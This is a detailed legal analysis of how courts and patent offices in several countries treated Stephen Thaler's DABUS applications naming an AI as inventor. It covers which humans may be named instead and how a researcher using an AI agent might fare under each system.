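Thaler also told the Japanese court that the TRIPS Agreement obliged Japan to protect machine-made inventions, because Article 27(1) requires members to grant patents for inventions in general. The judges replied that the agreement does not define "invention" and that machines had not been able to invent autonomously until recently. They therefore could not read the agreement as requiring patents for what machines produce.

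Thaler had some political support in India, where a parliamentary committee had recommended in 2021 that the country create a separate category of rights for AI-related inventions and review its patent and copyright statutes. The Indian official treated the recommendation as policy that could not alter the existing Act. The recommendation may even have hurt Thaler's case, since the committee would have had less reason to propose a new category if it thought existing law already covered machine-made inventions.

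The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit did not invite Congress to consider whether a machine can be an inventor, because it thought Congress had already answered that question. Thaler argued that excluding machines might conflict with the Constitution's aim of promoting "the progress of science and the useful arts". The court replied that the clause gives Congress a power, which it had used to pass the Patent Act, and that Thaler could not argue that limiting the Act to human inventors was unconstitutional.

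Germany's Federal Court of Justice saw no need to update the law. It held that an applicant who has used AI can normally name a human who contributed, so the constitutional protection of property did not require a new reading of "inventor". This reasoning depended on the court's claim, supported by publications from 2019 to 2023, that no existing system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. That claim may remain true even if AI improves considerably, because someone has to build and start even a very capable system. But the less the human does, the more the German answer depends on how small a contribution can make someone an inventor.

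Thaler is still asking a court to update patent law in Canada. According to Lenczner Slaght (2025), he argues in his December 2025 notice of appeal that the commissioner should have interpreted the Patent Act in light of changing technology. The Federal Court will have to decide whether the Act can be updated through interpretation or only by Parliament.

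## The places that accepted a machine inventor, and why

Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia held on 30 July 2021 that a machine could be an inventor under the existing patent statute, so Canada's Federal Court would not be the first court to reach that reading if it accepts one. Two days before the Australian ruling, South Africa's patent office had published a patent naming DABUS as the inventor. Accounts of the cases often group these two results, sometimes with a dissenting English judgment and an early acceptance in Saudi Arabia, though the four events have less in common than the grouping suggests.

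Three questions help to tell these places apart. Did a judge or official consider and decide whether a machine can be an inventor? Did the result survive appeal or later review? Did offices or courts then change their practice? A country where all three answers are yes would be a true exception to the pattern of refusal, and so far there is none. Germany and Switzerland do not belong on the list, because their courts rejected the machine and accepted Thaler as the inventor.

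| Event | Did anyone decide whether a machine can be an inventor? | Did the result last? | Did later practice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African patent, July 2021 | No known decision | Yes, without any known challenge | No sign of it |
| Australian trial judgment, July 2021 | Yes, in favor | No, a larger bench reversed it after eight months | No |
| English dissent, September 2021 | Yes, against | It never took effect | No |
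| Saudi acceptance, date unknown | Unclear, no reasons known | No, the office later refused the application | No |

### South Africa's patent

South Africa's Companies and Intellectual Property Commission published the patent in its Patent Journal on 28 July 2021, with Thaler as the owner. The office does not carry out substantive examination.

Accounts differ on what the office did check. Managing IP reported at the time that South Africa "does not offer formal examination", while the Artificial Inventor Project says that it does, and that the examination covers inventorship. The project is probably right, because its lawyers dealt with the office and Managing IP seems to have meant substantive examination. Its report went on to say that others could still object to the patent on grounds of novelty and inventiveness.

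No reasoned decision is known to exist. This is unsurprising, because patent offices give reasons when they refuse an application, and Thaler's was granted. He had nothing to appeal, and there was no opponent to demand an explanation.

Lawyers elsewhere have given South Africa's grant little weight. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, thinks it was probably due to the country's "basic formal application requirements". Kangxin's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* calls its significance "overblown", because the patent office does not examine statements of inventorship in PCT applications.

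The project fairly replies that inventorship is itself a formal matter. The British and Australian offices also rejected the DABUS applications at the formal stage, and those results count as refusals. Thaler also hid nothing, so an official who read the inventor's entry in the PCT application could have objected, as an Australian official did on seeing the same document.

An acceptance is weaker evidence of a patent office's view on machine inventors than a refusal. An official who refuses an application over the inventor's name must have noticed the name and found something wrong with it, while one who accepts it may have checked only that the inventor field was filled in. Singapore's office also cleared the application at the formal stage without ruling on the inventor. An official in South Africa may have concluded that a machine can invent, but the patent isn't evidence of that.

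The patent still gives Thaler a patent owner's usual rights in South Africa, and a normal term would run until September 2039. A challenger could start with the Indian patent office's finding that the container was obvious, although that finding concerned amended claims. A challenge to the naming of a machine as inventor would give a South African court its first chance to decide whether the law allows it.

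No report of a challenge, a license or an infringement suit has appeared in more than five years. This is little evidence of whether the patent would hold up in court, because litigation is expensive and a competitor would pay for it only if the patent interfered with its business.

### Justice Beach's reasoning in Australia

The Australian case began with a regulation, added only in 2015, that requires a PCT applicant to "provide the name of the inventor". In February 2021 the Deputy Commissioner of Patents decided that naming DABUS did not meet this requirement, and the application lapsed. The dispute took this form partly because Thaler had used the PCT. Justice Beach observed that an applicant who files directly in Australia has no express duty to name an inventor, though the standard form has a space for one.

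Behind the regulation stood section 15(1) of the Patents Act 1990, which lists the people who may receive a patent:

- (a) a person who is the inventor;
- (b) a person who would be entitled to have the patent assigned to them once it was granted;
- (c) a person who "derives title to the invention" from the inventor or from someone in (b);
- (d) the legal representative of a dead person from one of the other groups.

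The Act does not define "inventor", so Justice Beach began with ordinary language. "Inventor" is an agent noun, a noun made from a verb to name whoever or whatever performs the action. Agent nouns such as "dishwasher" and "lawnmower" can name things, and "computer", which once meant a person who did calculations, now almost always means a machine. The Commissioner of Patents had relied on dictionaries that define an inventor as "someone" who invents. The judge answered that dictionaries record past usage, and that nobody needed a word for a thing that invents until such things existed.

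He then asked, "Why cannot our own creations also create?", and argued that patent law already adapts to technology. Australian courts have broadened the meaning of "manner of manufacture", the phrase that defines what can be patented, as science has advanced. That phrase and "inventor" both come from the Statute of Monopolies, an English law of the 1620s, and he saw no sense in letting the meaning of only one of them change.

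Justice Beach also found support in the Act's purpose. Under a recently added clause, the patent system should promote economic wellbeing through innovation and the spread of technology, and he accepted Thaler's argument that recognizing machine inventors would serve these aims. He doubted that a suitable human could always be found, because sometimes none of the candidates, including the programmer, owner, operator, trainer and data supplier, may qualify as the inventor.

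He showed how awkward the alternative could be with an example from an article by Ryan Abbott, who leads Thaler's project. Someone asks an AI to design a better phone battery, and it produces a full technical report. If the inventor has to be human, the title might go to the first person who notices that the design is patentable, who could be an intern.

Even with DABUS as inventor, Thaler had to show that he was entitled to the patent. The judge accepted that a machine cannot own or assign anything, so Thaler could not rely on paragraph (a). But the judge thought Thaler might qualify under paragraph (b). If someone stole the invention and patented it, Thaler could demand that the thief assign him the patent, and DABUS would not have to assign anything.

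Thaler's case looked stronger still under paragraph (c). To "derive" something is to get it from a source, and Justice Beach saw no requirement that the source had owned it first. Thaler owned the computer and the copyright in the program, and he had possessed the invention from the moment DABUS produced it. The judge compared him to the owner of an animal, who also owns its young.

His last point was that the Deputy Commissioner had used a procedural rule to block an application before anyone had examined it. The regulation requires only a name at the formal stage. Section 15 governs who may receive a patent at the end of the process, which was still years away.

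The ruling was narrower than the headlines about it. Justice Beach called DABUS only semi-autonomous and accepted Thaler's description of it "for present purposes". He sent the application back to the patent office, and Australia never granted a patent. He declined to consider the foreign decisions because each depended on its own statute.

### The Full Court's answers

Five other judges of the Federal Court of Australia, sitting as the Full Court, unanimously reversed his decision on 13 April 2022. *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022) addresses most of the steps in his reasoning, some more convincingly than others.

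On language, the five judges relied on how courts had used the word "inventor", though they did not deny that an agent noun can describe a thing. Courts in earlier Australian cases had treated the inventor as the person responsible for the inventive concept. The judges conceded that none of those cases had involved a machine, and that the word "person" in them did not settle the matter. But in all of them the courts had assumed that an invention comes from a human mind and that the patent rewards human ingenuity.

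The judges read section 15(1) as a chain that starts with the inventor in paragraph (a), whom they took to be a natural person. "Inventor" should have the same meaning in paragraph (c), and the first assignment under paragraph (b) would "most naturally" come from the inventor too. They also rejected the Deputy Commissioner's view that "person" in paragraph (a) could include a company. Australian law therefore clearly excludes companies as inventors, while the European Patent Office's formula does not clearly exclude them.

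This argument against Justice Beach's reading is weaker than the Full Court acknowledged. "A person who is the inventor" can imply that some inventors are not persons, in which case "inventor" means the same in both paragraphs. The judges also never addressed his example of the thief in their own analysis.

The history of the Act is much harder for him to answer. Under the patent statutes of 1903 and 1952, every application had to trace back to an "actual inventor", who might be dead or living abroad. In its explanatory memorandum for the present Act, the government said that, broadly, only the inventor or a person deriving rights from the inventor could receive a patent. Nothing suggested that Parliament had meant to change who counted as an inventor. Legislative history was also decisive in the New Zealand case a year later.

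In arguing for flexibility, he had relied on a 2015 decision of the High Court, Australia's highest court, about patents on isolated gene sequences. That decision described how the idea of a patentable invention grows with technology. The Full Court cited the same decision against that argument, because the majority had also said that an invention must be "something brought about by human action".

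The judges' sharpest criticism was that Justice Beach, in their view, had started from a policy he found desirable, attributed it to the statute and then called it the statute's purpose. They warned that courts must not do this. He had also written several pages on neural networks and drug research using material that neither side had put in evidence. The judges did not say that his policy was bad. They listed questions for lawmakers, such as who should own a machine's inventions and whether the test for obviousness should change, and said that these needed attention "with some urgency".

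The judges dealt briefly with title and timing. Thaler could not get a patent without a human inventor at the start of the chain of title, whatever rights he had in the machine's output. The Deputy Commissioner had been entitled to act at the formal stage because the form named something that could not legally be an inventor. Both sides had also asked the courts to decide whether a machine could be an inventor.

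The Full Court also rejected an assumption that had influenced Justice Beach, that AI output would be unpatentable unless the machine could be the inventor. The parties had agreed as a fact that Thaler was not the inventor, but the judges said that whether someone is an inventor is a question of law, and that nobody had explored whether this invention had a human inventor.

### The High Court's refusal to hear the case

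That agreed fact ended the case. On 11 November 2022, three judges of the High Court of Australia heard Thaler's request for permission to appeal and refused it after a four-minute break. They said only that the case was "not the appropriate vehicle" for the questions he wanted to raise.

Their questions during the hearing explain why. Justice Edelman said Thaler was asking the court to choose between a machine inventor and no inventor, which might be a false choice if Thaler himself could be the inventor. He said the court was "groping in the dark" without argument on that point. He thought Thaler could easily have raised the issue by naming himself and letting the office reject him.

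Thaler's lawyer replied that Thaler would not put a name on the form if he believed it was wrong. He added that Thaler could not legally be the inventor, because he had not taken the final creative step. Justice Edelman pointed out that nobody in the case would argue that Thaler could be, and asked whether the court should appoint someone to do so. The lawyer thought not. When questioned, the Commissioner's lawyer accepted that an AI-made invention might have no inventor under the Act, though she said a court might still find a human one.

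Allens, Thaler's own solicitors, give the same explanation for the refusal in *AI generated inventions remain unpatentable in Australia for now* (2022). According to the patent blog Patentology (2022), the judges seemed open to finding a human inventor in a future case, or even to a patent with no inventor. The refusal left the Full Court's ruling in force without endorsing its reasoning.

### The dissent in England

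Lord Justice Birss did not think DABUS was an inventor, though commentators sometimes count him as a second judge who sided with it. In the Court of Appeal's *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021), he wanted Thaler's British applications to proceed, but he held that under the Patents Act 1977 the inventor is the person who actually devised the invention. "Machines are not persons," he wrote, and the other two judges agreed on this.

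The judges disagreed over section 13(2), which requires a patent applicant to identify the person or persons "whom he believes to be the inventor" and, if the inventor is someone else, to indicate how he acquired the right to the patent. An application without this information counts as withdrawn. Lord Justice Birss thought the case was really about this provision and that the lawyers, "distracted by glamour", had missed it.

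His argument depended on why Parliament wrote the section. The previous Act, from 1949, required applicants to name the true inventor and file that person's written consent. A government committee chaired by Banks reported in 1970 that employers often could not tell whose consent they needed, and that they could lose the patent over an honest mistake. The patent office could not check the declarations anyway. The committee recommended asking applicants only who they believed the inventor was, and leaving disputes over ownership to people who claimed the invention for themselves.

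Lord Justice Birss found support in a 1980s case that neither side had mentioned in argument. The judge in that case had said that an applicant could explain his right with the words "by assignment", and that the office did not have to be satisfied that the claim was valid. The office could, however, object to a statement that was incomplete on its own terms. For example, if applicant C relied on a transfer from A to B, the statement would not explain how C acquired the right.

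In the dissenting judge's view, Thaler passed this test. He had honestly said he believed no person was the inventor, and nobody suggested that he was hiding one. He had also claimed the right to the patents under a rule that a machine's owner owns its inventions. That claim was complete if the rule existed, and it was not the office's job to decide whether it did. Under the dissent, the patents would have named no inventor, whereas South Africa's patent names DABUS.

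He did think such a rule of ownership was possible and, like Justice Beach, used a thief as his example. A burglar who copied the description of the invention from Thaler's office and patented it would have breached Thaler's confidence. He thought it would be odd if a court could find that breach but could not find that Thaler had the better claim to the patent. But he left the question open because he did not need to answer it.

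Lord Justice Arnold, the other patent specialist on the panel, thought Thaler had failed to answer the question on the form. Thaler had deliberately named a non-person, an answer Arnold called "a legal impossibility", according to IPWatchdog's *DABUS Defeated Again* (2021). Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing agreed that the applications had failed. Bird & Bird's *UK Court of Appeal rejects DABUS patent application* explains that the majority held that the office must assess whether the applicant has identified an inventor within the meaning of the Act and a known legal basis for his right. The UK Supreme Court later sided with the majority.

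Lord Justice Birss's dissent is strong on history. It also points out an awkward feature of the British system: if Thaler had falsely named himself as the inventor, the office would have taken his word for it and granted the patents. The majority's approach therefore penalized an applicant for candor. But Birss's approach had a drawback, which he openly accepted. Only a person who claims the patent for himself can challenge the owner's right to it, and there was no sign of such a person, so Thaler's theory of ownership might never have been tested.

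### Saudi Arabia's change of position

The Saudi record is limited. The project says that the application was refused in Saudi Arabia "after first being accepted". It lists two documents for the case, "Formalities Rejected" and "Formalities Accepted".

Those labels suggest that the office never assessed the quality of the inventions. It cleared the application at the formal stage, then refused it on formal grounds, and the obvious formal problem was the inventor's name. If so, the acceptance resembled Singapore's clearance more than Justice Beach's ruling.

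Two other sources complicate this account. The National's *AI robots cannot be classed as inventors* (2021) reported that a hearing was pending in Saudi Arabia that September. An office usually holds a hearing because it has found something to discuss, so the acceptance may have followed some argument about DABUS. But *The Patentability of Artificial Intelligence Invention*, a set of slides by AlMarzouqi, a legal adviser at a Saudi telecommunications company, described the office as still deciding whether DABUS was eligible.

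None of these sources gives the office's reasons for either step. An official may have accepted the form without thinking about the inventor, and a colleague may have noticed the problem later. The office may equally have agreed with Thaler at first and changed its position as refusals accumulated abroad. That would be more interesting, because it would mean one country had moved to join the others, but there is no evidence for it.

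### What produced the exceptions

A lack of reasoned review is the best explanation for South Africa's acceptance of a machine inventor and a plausible one for Saudi Arabia's. If so, acceptances should tend not to survive close review. Saudi Arabia's did not, and Australia's patent office objected to the same PCT application that South Africa's accepted. No one is known to have reviewed the South African acceptance since.

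Purposive interpretation, or reading a law in light of its purpose, explains only the Australian judgment, and only in part. American and New Zealand judges rejected similar arguments about innovation, and the Full Court had the same purpose clause before it as Justice Beach. The agreed facts also helped Thaler. Because everyone accepted that he was not the inventor, the judge had to choose between a machine inventor and no inventor, and having no inventor seemed to defeat the Act's purpose.

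But the agreement cannot have been decisive. In England, the patent office conceded for the purposes of the appeal that DABUS was the "actual deviser" of the inventions, the British Act's phrase for an inventor, but Lord Justice Birss rejected the concession as wrong in law. He and the Australian judge faced much the same position and were both sympathetic to Thaler's applications, yet they reached opposite conclusions about whether DABUS could be an inventor. The Australian result seems to have depended a good deal on which judge heard the case.

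A narrow view of the patent office's role explains the whole English dissent and Justice Beach's point about timing. The view is only that the official handling the application is the wrong person to decide whether machines can invent, so a judge can hold it without believing that they can.

Of these three causes, a lack of review is the most likely to recur in other fields of law. Company registers and product notification schemes often accept filings without testing them, so an unusual entry can pass in one country and fail in another even though their rules are the same. These differences can persist because nobody has to revisit an entry that goes unchallenged. South Africa's patent still stands more than four years after the Australian ruling was overturned.

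Purposive readings will recur wherever a statute leaves a word undefined and states its aims broadly. They may be short-lived if the losing side can appeal and does, as in Australia, where the reading lasted less than nine months.

Countries can agree on the underlying rule and still disagree about an office's role, which makes this kind of disagreement harder to spot. It is likely to arise when a law requires people to state what they believe but does not say whether the office may reject a statement it thinks is legally wrong. One office would then refuse the filing at once, while another would accept it and wait for a rival to complain.

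## Which human may be named instead

After courts ruled that DABUS could not be an inventor, Thaler could still get a patent by naming a person, most obviously himself. The rulings left it largely unclear whether he would qualify, because a rule that inventors must be human doesn't determine which of the people involved with a machine is the inventor. It could be whoever built it, owned it, trained it or gave it a task, or whoever noticed that the result was worth patenting.

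In Germany and at the EPO, Thaler named himself as the inventor and added that he caused DABUS to generate the invention. Germany's highest civil court accepted this wording in 2024, but an EPO board rejected it in 2026. Between those decisions, a Swiss court accepted him as the inventor with nothing added to his name, and an English court rejected him when he added a different statement. The decisions differ partly because of the laws, but more because of the papers he filed.

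An applicant can make statements about the inventor in three places: the space for the inventor's name on the official form, an addendum attached to the form, and the description, which is the technical text of the application that the office publishes. Thaler used all three, and his troubles mostly came from writing one thing on the form and something else in the other two.

### Germany accepts the sentence

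Thaler offered the German courts four versions of his request. In the first, he named DABUS as the inventor, care of himself. In the second, he asked for a ruling that no inventor was necessary. In the third, he named himself on the form but added to the description that DABUS, an AI, had created the invention. In the fourth, he named himself on the form as the person who had caused DABUS to generate it. The Federal Patent Court accepted only the fourth. The president of the patent office appealed the acceptance and Thaler appealed the rejections, but the Federal Court of Justice dismissed both appeals.

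The judges took their standard from earlier cases about joint inventors, which do not require a person's contribution to be inventive on its own. Courts exclude only work done on another person's instructions and contributions that did not influence the overall success. When an AI system helped find the solution, a human contribution is therefore enough if it significantly influenced the overall success.

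The court saw no need to decide what kind of contribution that must be, because it believed that no existing system works without human preparation or influence, so there would always be someone to name. It listed possibilities from the legal literature: making, owning or possessing the system, programming or training it in a special way, starting the search, and checking and selecting from its results.

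The court was thus sure that a human inventor existed but had not settled how to identify one. This did not matter in Thaler's case because he had built, owned, trained and used the machine himself. If four people at a company had each done one of those things, their employer could not tell from the ruling which of them to name.

Thaler also argued that this approach would force him to break the German rule that statements to the patent office must be true, because he believed the machine had done the inventing. The judges replied that an applicant can think an AI made the main contribution and still truthfully name a person, since a smaller human contribution can also make someone an inventor. The applicant must judge this from what he knows, and the office generally does not check it. A mistake has no direct effect on the application. Anyone who claims to be the real inventor can bring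 separate proceedings to take over the application and correct the name.

The judges accepted the sentence on the form because they understood it to describe DABUS as a means Thaler had used. They called the addition legally irrelevant, and the office could ignore it when recording his name. The note in the description failed because a reader could not tell whether Thaler was mentioning a tool or denying that he was the inventor.

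The court accepted the version in which the inventor caused an AI to generate the invention, because a human had done something. It rejected the version in which an AI generated the invention. The headnotes of the German original, Bundesgerichtshof (2024), use the verb "generate" in both versions, so the verb did not make the difference.

### Switzerland looks at what Thaler did

The Swiss court examined the facts much more closely. It held a public hearing in October 2024 and then asked Thaler for evidence of how DABUS had produced the invention. He replied with a written declaration. According to its judgment, Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2025), both sides agreed that he had helped supply the data and train the system, and had sent the result to his patent attorneys.

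Thaler and the Swiss patent office disagreed about everything else he might have done. Thaler said DABUS had worked without anyone giving it a problem, and cited one of his own publications. The office called that technically impossible but did not explain what human contribution it thought necessary. The court doubted Thaler's account and left the question open.

The court relied instead on the last step. Thaler had written that the system turned its chains of concepts into ordinary language, "which I then provided to my attorneys". The judges concluded that he had received the finished solution and recognized for himself that it was an invention he could protect. Together with the data and the training, this was enough to make him the inventor.

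The inference is rather weak. People can forward a document to a lawyer without having judged it patentable, and Thaler had told the British and European offices that the machine, not a person, had identified what was new. The Swiss judges did not discuss those statements.

The judges reviewed a dispute among scholars over whom to name as the inventor. Some would name the person who assembled the data in a special way, and others the user who gave the system a problem. Most favor the person who sees the output and recognizes it as a patentable invention. The judges found this majority view understandable, because patent law is concerned with the result and not how it was reached, and even accidental inventions can be patentable. They were not persuaded that investing in the means of invention makes someone an inventor. *AI cannot be an inventor* (Züst, Ling and colleagues, 2025) points out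 that the patent office had also argued that owning the system was not enough. The court broadly agreed with the office about ownership but accepted Thaler as the inventor because of what he had done.

The judgment sets a less definite threshold than some summaries suggest. The court left largely open which contribution makes a person an inventor, adding only that someone who makes several relevant contributions is a natural candidate for co-inventor. The Federal Administrative Court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), is firmer, stating that a person must both contribute to the AI process and recognize the invention. A lawyer who relied on the release alone might treat recognition as a fixed requirement, though the judges did not go that far.

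The judges were also lenient about timing. They agreed with the patent office that the sixteen-month period for naming an inventor had ended long before Thaler first proposed himself in August 2021, but still ordered the office to continue the examination with his name. They did not explain how the two conclusions fit together. Because Thaler got only his third choice, the court treated him as having won one sixth of the case and charged him 3,500 of the 4,200 francs in costs.

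### Britain finds a contradiction

Thaler never asked a British court to accept the wording he used in Germany. His British application was a divisional filed in May 2022, and he named no human inventor on the first two forms. On 22 December 2023, two days after he lost in the UK Supreme Court, he filed a third form naming himself.

He attached an addendum headed "A machine called 'DABUS' conceived of the present invention". He wrote that he owned, built, trained and used DABUS but was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". According to him, the machine had received only general training, had conceived of the invention independently and had identified it as new and important. He also added a note to the description saying that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously.

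In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*, the deputy judge, Michael Tappin, explained that the patent office does not investigate whether a genuine and plausible statement about the inventor is correct, but it can reject one that is "obviously defective". He gave the example of an applicant who names himself and Dr X as inventors but explains that Dr X devised the invention and he is merely her employer. The office can see without investigating that the applicant should not be on the list. Thaler's form had the same defect, because the papers he filed with it identified DABUS as the deviser.

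Thaler said that his understanding of the law had changed after the Supreme Court's decision, but his belief about the facts had not. The judge did not find this logical, since the decision had not changed what makes a human an inventor. But he accepted that Thaler might have changed his mind, so he judged the third form only against the statements that came with it.

Thaler's lawyers suggested four contributions that might be enough to make a person the inventor: designing or training the system, causing it to generate the invention, owning it, or being the first to appreciate its output. The judge said this was not the occasion to decide. He found the German and Swiss rulings interesting but noted that they arose under different legislation. British law may therefore end up matching either of them. In the 2023 case, Lord Kitchin had said that the outcome might well have been different if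 Thaler had claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool".

Better wording might not have saved this application. The judge also held that its parent application counted as withdrawn from June 2021, almost eleven months before Thaler filed the divisional. The divisional therefore could not keep the earlier filing date, and the patent office thought it highly likely that the invention would then no longer count as new, because the parent had already been published.

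### The European Patent Office refuses the same sentence

Thaler filed nearly the same text at the EPO on the day he filed the British addendum, and the British copy referred to "this European patent application". By then he had tried naming DABUS, naming nobody, and naming himself "by virtue of being the owner" of the system, according to the examiners' November 2024 decision (EPO 2024).

The examiners considered the form and the accompanying papers "mutually exclusive". Thaler answered that under Rule 19(2) the EPO does not verify whether a designation is accurate, so the examiners should check only whether the form named a human. They replied that the application has to satisfy the European Patent Convention as a whole. Patently-O's *DABUS AI Again Denied European Patent* (2024) called this reply perhaps the most notable part of the decision. The examiners also did not follow the German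 ruling, because it concerned a different law and a designation in another language.

Thaler appealed to an EPO Technical Board of Appeal, which was more receptive to his legal position. In *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026), the board concluded that an invention developed with AI can have a human inventor. It reasoned that using an AI system always takes some human input, so it should in principle be possible to identify someone who made a causal contribution. The board described this as in line with the German ruling and, like the German court, did not decide what kind of contribution is enough. It still refused every version of the designation that it considered.

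Thaler's main request combined his name on the form with the "conceived" addendum. The board treated the addendum as part of the form, partly because of its title, and found that it contradicted the rest of the form. Thaler had cast doubt on whether he was the inventor at all, rather than just adding that he had used a machine.

In the next two requests he softened the addendum to read that he had "caused" DABUS "to conceive of" the invention. He presented this as a translation of the sentence the German court had accepted. The board doubted that the two were equivalent but did not base its decision on this. Its doubt seems justified, because "generate" can describe what a tool does, as when software generates a report, whereas conceiving an invention means forming the idea of it, which is what inventors do. Thaler had also kept the statement that DABUS identified what was new about the invention,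 which the board called "the core work of an inventor". The Swiss judges had also valued identifying what was new, but believed that Thaler had done it himself.

To avoid translation problems, Thaler then wrote the original German sentence on the EPO's form, without an addendum. The board still found the designation unclear. The EPO's Form 1002 is for applicants who are not the inventor or not the only inventor, so mentioning DABUS beside Thaler's name might suggest a second inventor. The German form is also for applicants who invented alone, and Thaler had expressly stated on it that the inventor was the applicant.

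This is the least convincing part of the decision. The sentence names one person and describes what he did with a machine, and the German judges could tell from it that DABUS was a tool, not a co-inventor. The board did not explain why the heading of a form should change that reading. But it had reason to insist on clarity, because under the Convention the designation determines who has the right to the patent.

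Thaler filed his last version of the designation on 12 January 2026, less than four weeks before the board's hearing. It gave only his name, with the form's unsuitable heading crossed out. He argued that he had no precedent for how to describe the use of AI without undermining the designation. The board replied that the EPO had indicated in 2021 that nothing prevented a machine's owner or user from naming himself. The examiners had also invited him twice to file a new request at their own hearing, and he had declined both times. Accepting the new version now would have meant sending the case back to the examiners to deal with their other objections.

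The board wrote only that it would refuse to admit the plain version even if it overcame the problem prima facie. Some readers take this as approval, and CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* reports that the plain version "prima facie overcomes" the problem. The question may return, because a further divisional application is already on file, according to Just Patent Law's *T 0528/25* (2026). Naming the right inventor would still not guarantee a patent. The examiners had provisionally objected that the application doesn't teach how to make a "fractal" wall, and that a drawing of two supposedly identical containers shows two different ones.

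| What Thaler filed | Germany | Switzerland | United Kingdom | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His name alone | Not requested | Accepted | Not filed; the office said it would not have objected | Not considered, filed too late |
| His name, and that he caused DABUS to generate the invention | Accepted | Not requested | Not filed | Refused |
| His name, and that he caused DABUS to conceive the invention | Not requested | Not requested | Not filed | Refused |
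| His name, and that DABUS created or conceived the invention | Refused | Not requested | Refused | Refused |

### The American test of conception

Thaler is not known to have asked the American office to accept him as the inventor instead of DABUS, so there is no American ruling comparable to those in the table. The United States has a developed test for inventorship, which the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) restated in November 2025. Its examiners are to ask who conceived the invention, meaning who formed in their mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A "general goal or research plan" is not enough. The person must have known every feature of the claimed invention so clearly that someone with ordinary skill could make it without extensive research.

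The office has issued two sets of instructions on how this applies to AI. In the earlier one, from February 2024, USPTO (2024) borrowed a test that courts use for joint inventors, the Pannu factors, which take their name from a 1998 case. To qualify, a person had to contribute significantly to the invention, even if they had worked alone with an AI system. The office added some principles:

- Giving an AI system a problem may not make someone an inventor, although a prompt that someone builds to draw out a particular solution might.
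- Recognizing that an output is an invention does not necessarily make someone an inventor, particularly if its usefulness would be apparent to an ordinary specialist.
- Designing or training a system can count if the person did it with a specific problem in view.
- Owning or overseeing a system is not enough.

Thaler would have struggled under these principles. By his own account, he had given DABUS only general training and no particular problem to solve, and the machine had recognized the result. The Swiss court accepted him because of general training and recognition, which are close to what the American office had said might not be enough.

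USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew all of this. The office explained that the Pannu factors apply only between people, so they do not apply when one person works with a machine. That person must meet the ordinary test of conception. The office compared AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases, and said that AI systems can provide services and generate ideas without becoming inventors. According to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025), the change implements a January 2025 executive order that directed agencies to revise the previous administration's AI policies.

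It is hard to tell whether the new guidance is stricter or more lenient. Someone who works alone with an AI system must now have conceived the whole invention, whereas a significant contribution used to be enough. But the office also dropped its explicit warnings about ownership and mere recognition, and now describes a system that generates ideas as a tool. Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* stresses that the guidance does not change court precedent, and advises applicants to ensure that a human conceived each element they claim.

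The American test can affect applications that begin abroad. To keep the date of an earlier foreign filing, an American application must have at least one human inventor in common with it. The USPTO will not honor the date of a foreign application that names an AI system as the only inventor, which would include a filing like the one South Africa accepted. An American application could also lose the earlier date if a German applicant had named the person who trained the system but American law regarded only the person who used it as the inventor, because the two applications would then have no inventor in common.

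### Differences of rule, fact and paperwork

Much of the disagreement in Europe came from paperwork. Germany, Britain and the EPO all refused Thaler, for much the same reasons, when he named himself but also stated that DABUS had created or conceived the invention. This is real convergence in how they applied the law. Two of them ruled differently only on the "caused to generate" sentence, and the EPO's board attributed that difference partly to the design of its form.

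The tribunals also differed in how they established the facts. The Swiss court asked Thaler what he had done and drew its own conclusion, while the British judge and the EPO's board asked only whether his written statements were consistent. As a result, Swiss law treats Thaler as the person who recognized the invention, but the British and European refusals rest on papers in which he credited DABUS. The German court made no finding about what he personally did, because it had decided that his assessment was not open to review at that stage.

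The remaining differences concern the rule itself and have rarely been tested. Germany requires a significant influence on the result, while the Swiss court favored recognition combined with other contributions. The United States requires conception. Neither the British court nor the EPO's board has chosen a standard. The PhilTech Talks abstract *Inventorship and IP after Knowledge-Creating AI* criticizes rulings like the Swiss one for formally keeping the human requirement while the human contribution becomes "increasingly nominal". The criticism fits the Swiss finding about the attorneys quite well, but it applies less to the American test, under which a nominal contribution should fail if examined.

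If Thaler had named only himself as inventor, and done so on time, all five patent systems could have reached the same result under different rules. Nobody would have noticed the differences until there was a dispute over a granted patent. The Swiss court accepted his name alone, and the German court had no objection to his name on the form. Counsel for the British office told the Supreme Court that the office would not have challenged such a form. The USPTO presumes that the named inventors are the right ones, and the EPO would probably have accepted him too.

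### A researcher who gives an AI agent a broad goal

Few inventors work as Thaler says he did. More typically, a researcher might ask an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, to find a coating that keeps ice off aircraft wings. The agent reads the literature, runs simulations and returns twenty formulas with a report on each. She selects one, and her employer applies for a patent naming her as the inventor.

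She should have no difficulty at the filing stage in any of the five systems, provided that the papers do not contradict naming her as the inventor. Stating that she caused the agent to generate the formula would be safe in Germany but risky at the EPO, and stating that the agent conceived it would be unwise anywhere.

Suppose a court has to decide years later whether she was the inventor. She started the search and selected from its results, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice lists both as contributions that might count. Her position would be strong if most of the formulas were useless and she found the one that worked. If all twenty worked equally well, it would be harder to argue that her choice influenced the success.

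A Swiss court might accept her because she recognized the output as an invention. But Thaler had also supplied data and trained the system, so the judgment in his case does not quite cover her. Britain has no ruling on the point. The inventor under British law is the "actual deviser", and a challenger could argue that she chose the formula without devising it. The EPO's board would look for a causal contribution, which she seems to have made, but it has not said how large the contribution must be.

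The United States is the riskiest of the five for her. Her goal was broad, and setting a broad goal does not count as conception. After reading the report she could describe the formula in full, which the USPTO treats as important evidence, but she learned the idea from the agent rather than forming it herself. Her lawyer would cite the 2025 guidance, which treats AI as a tool that may generate ideas. Her opponent would answer that even that guidance requires a human to have conceived the invention. The 2024 guidance would probably have counted against her, and although the office has withdrawn it, a court could still find its reasoning about recognition persuasive.

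If she gave the agent detailed requirements, tested the candidates in a laboratory and changed an ingredient because of what she found, she would have a good claim in all five systems. Züst and colleagues therefore advise companies to record how people identified the problem, shaped the solution and directed the AI system.

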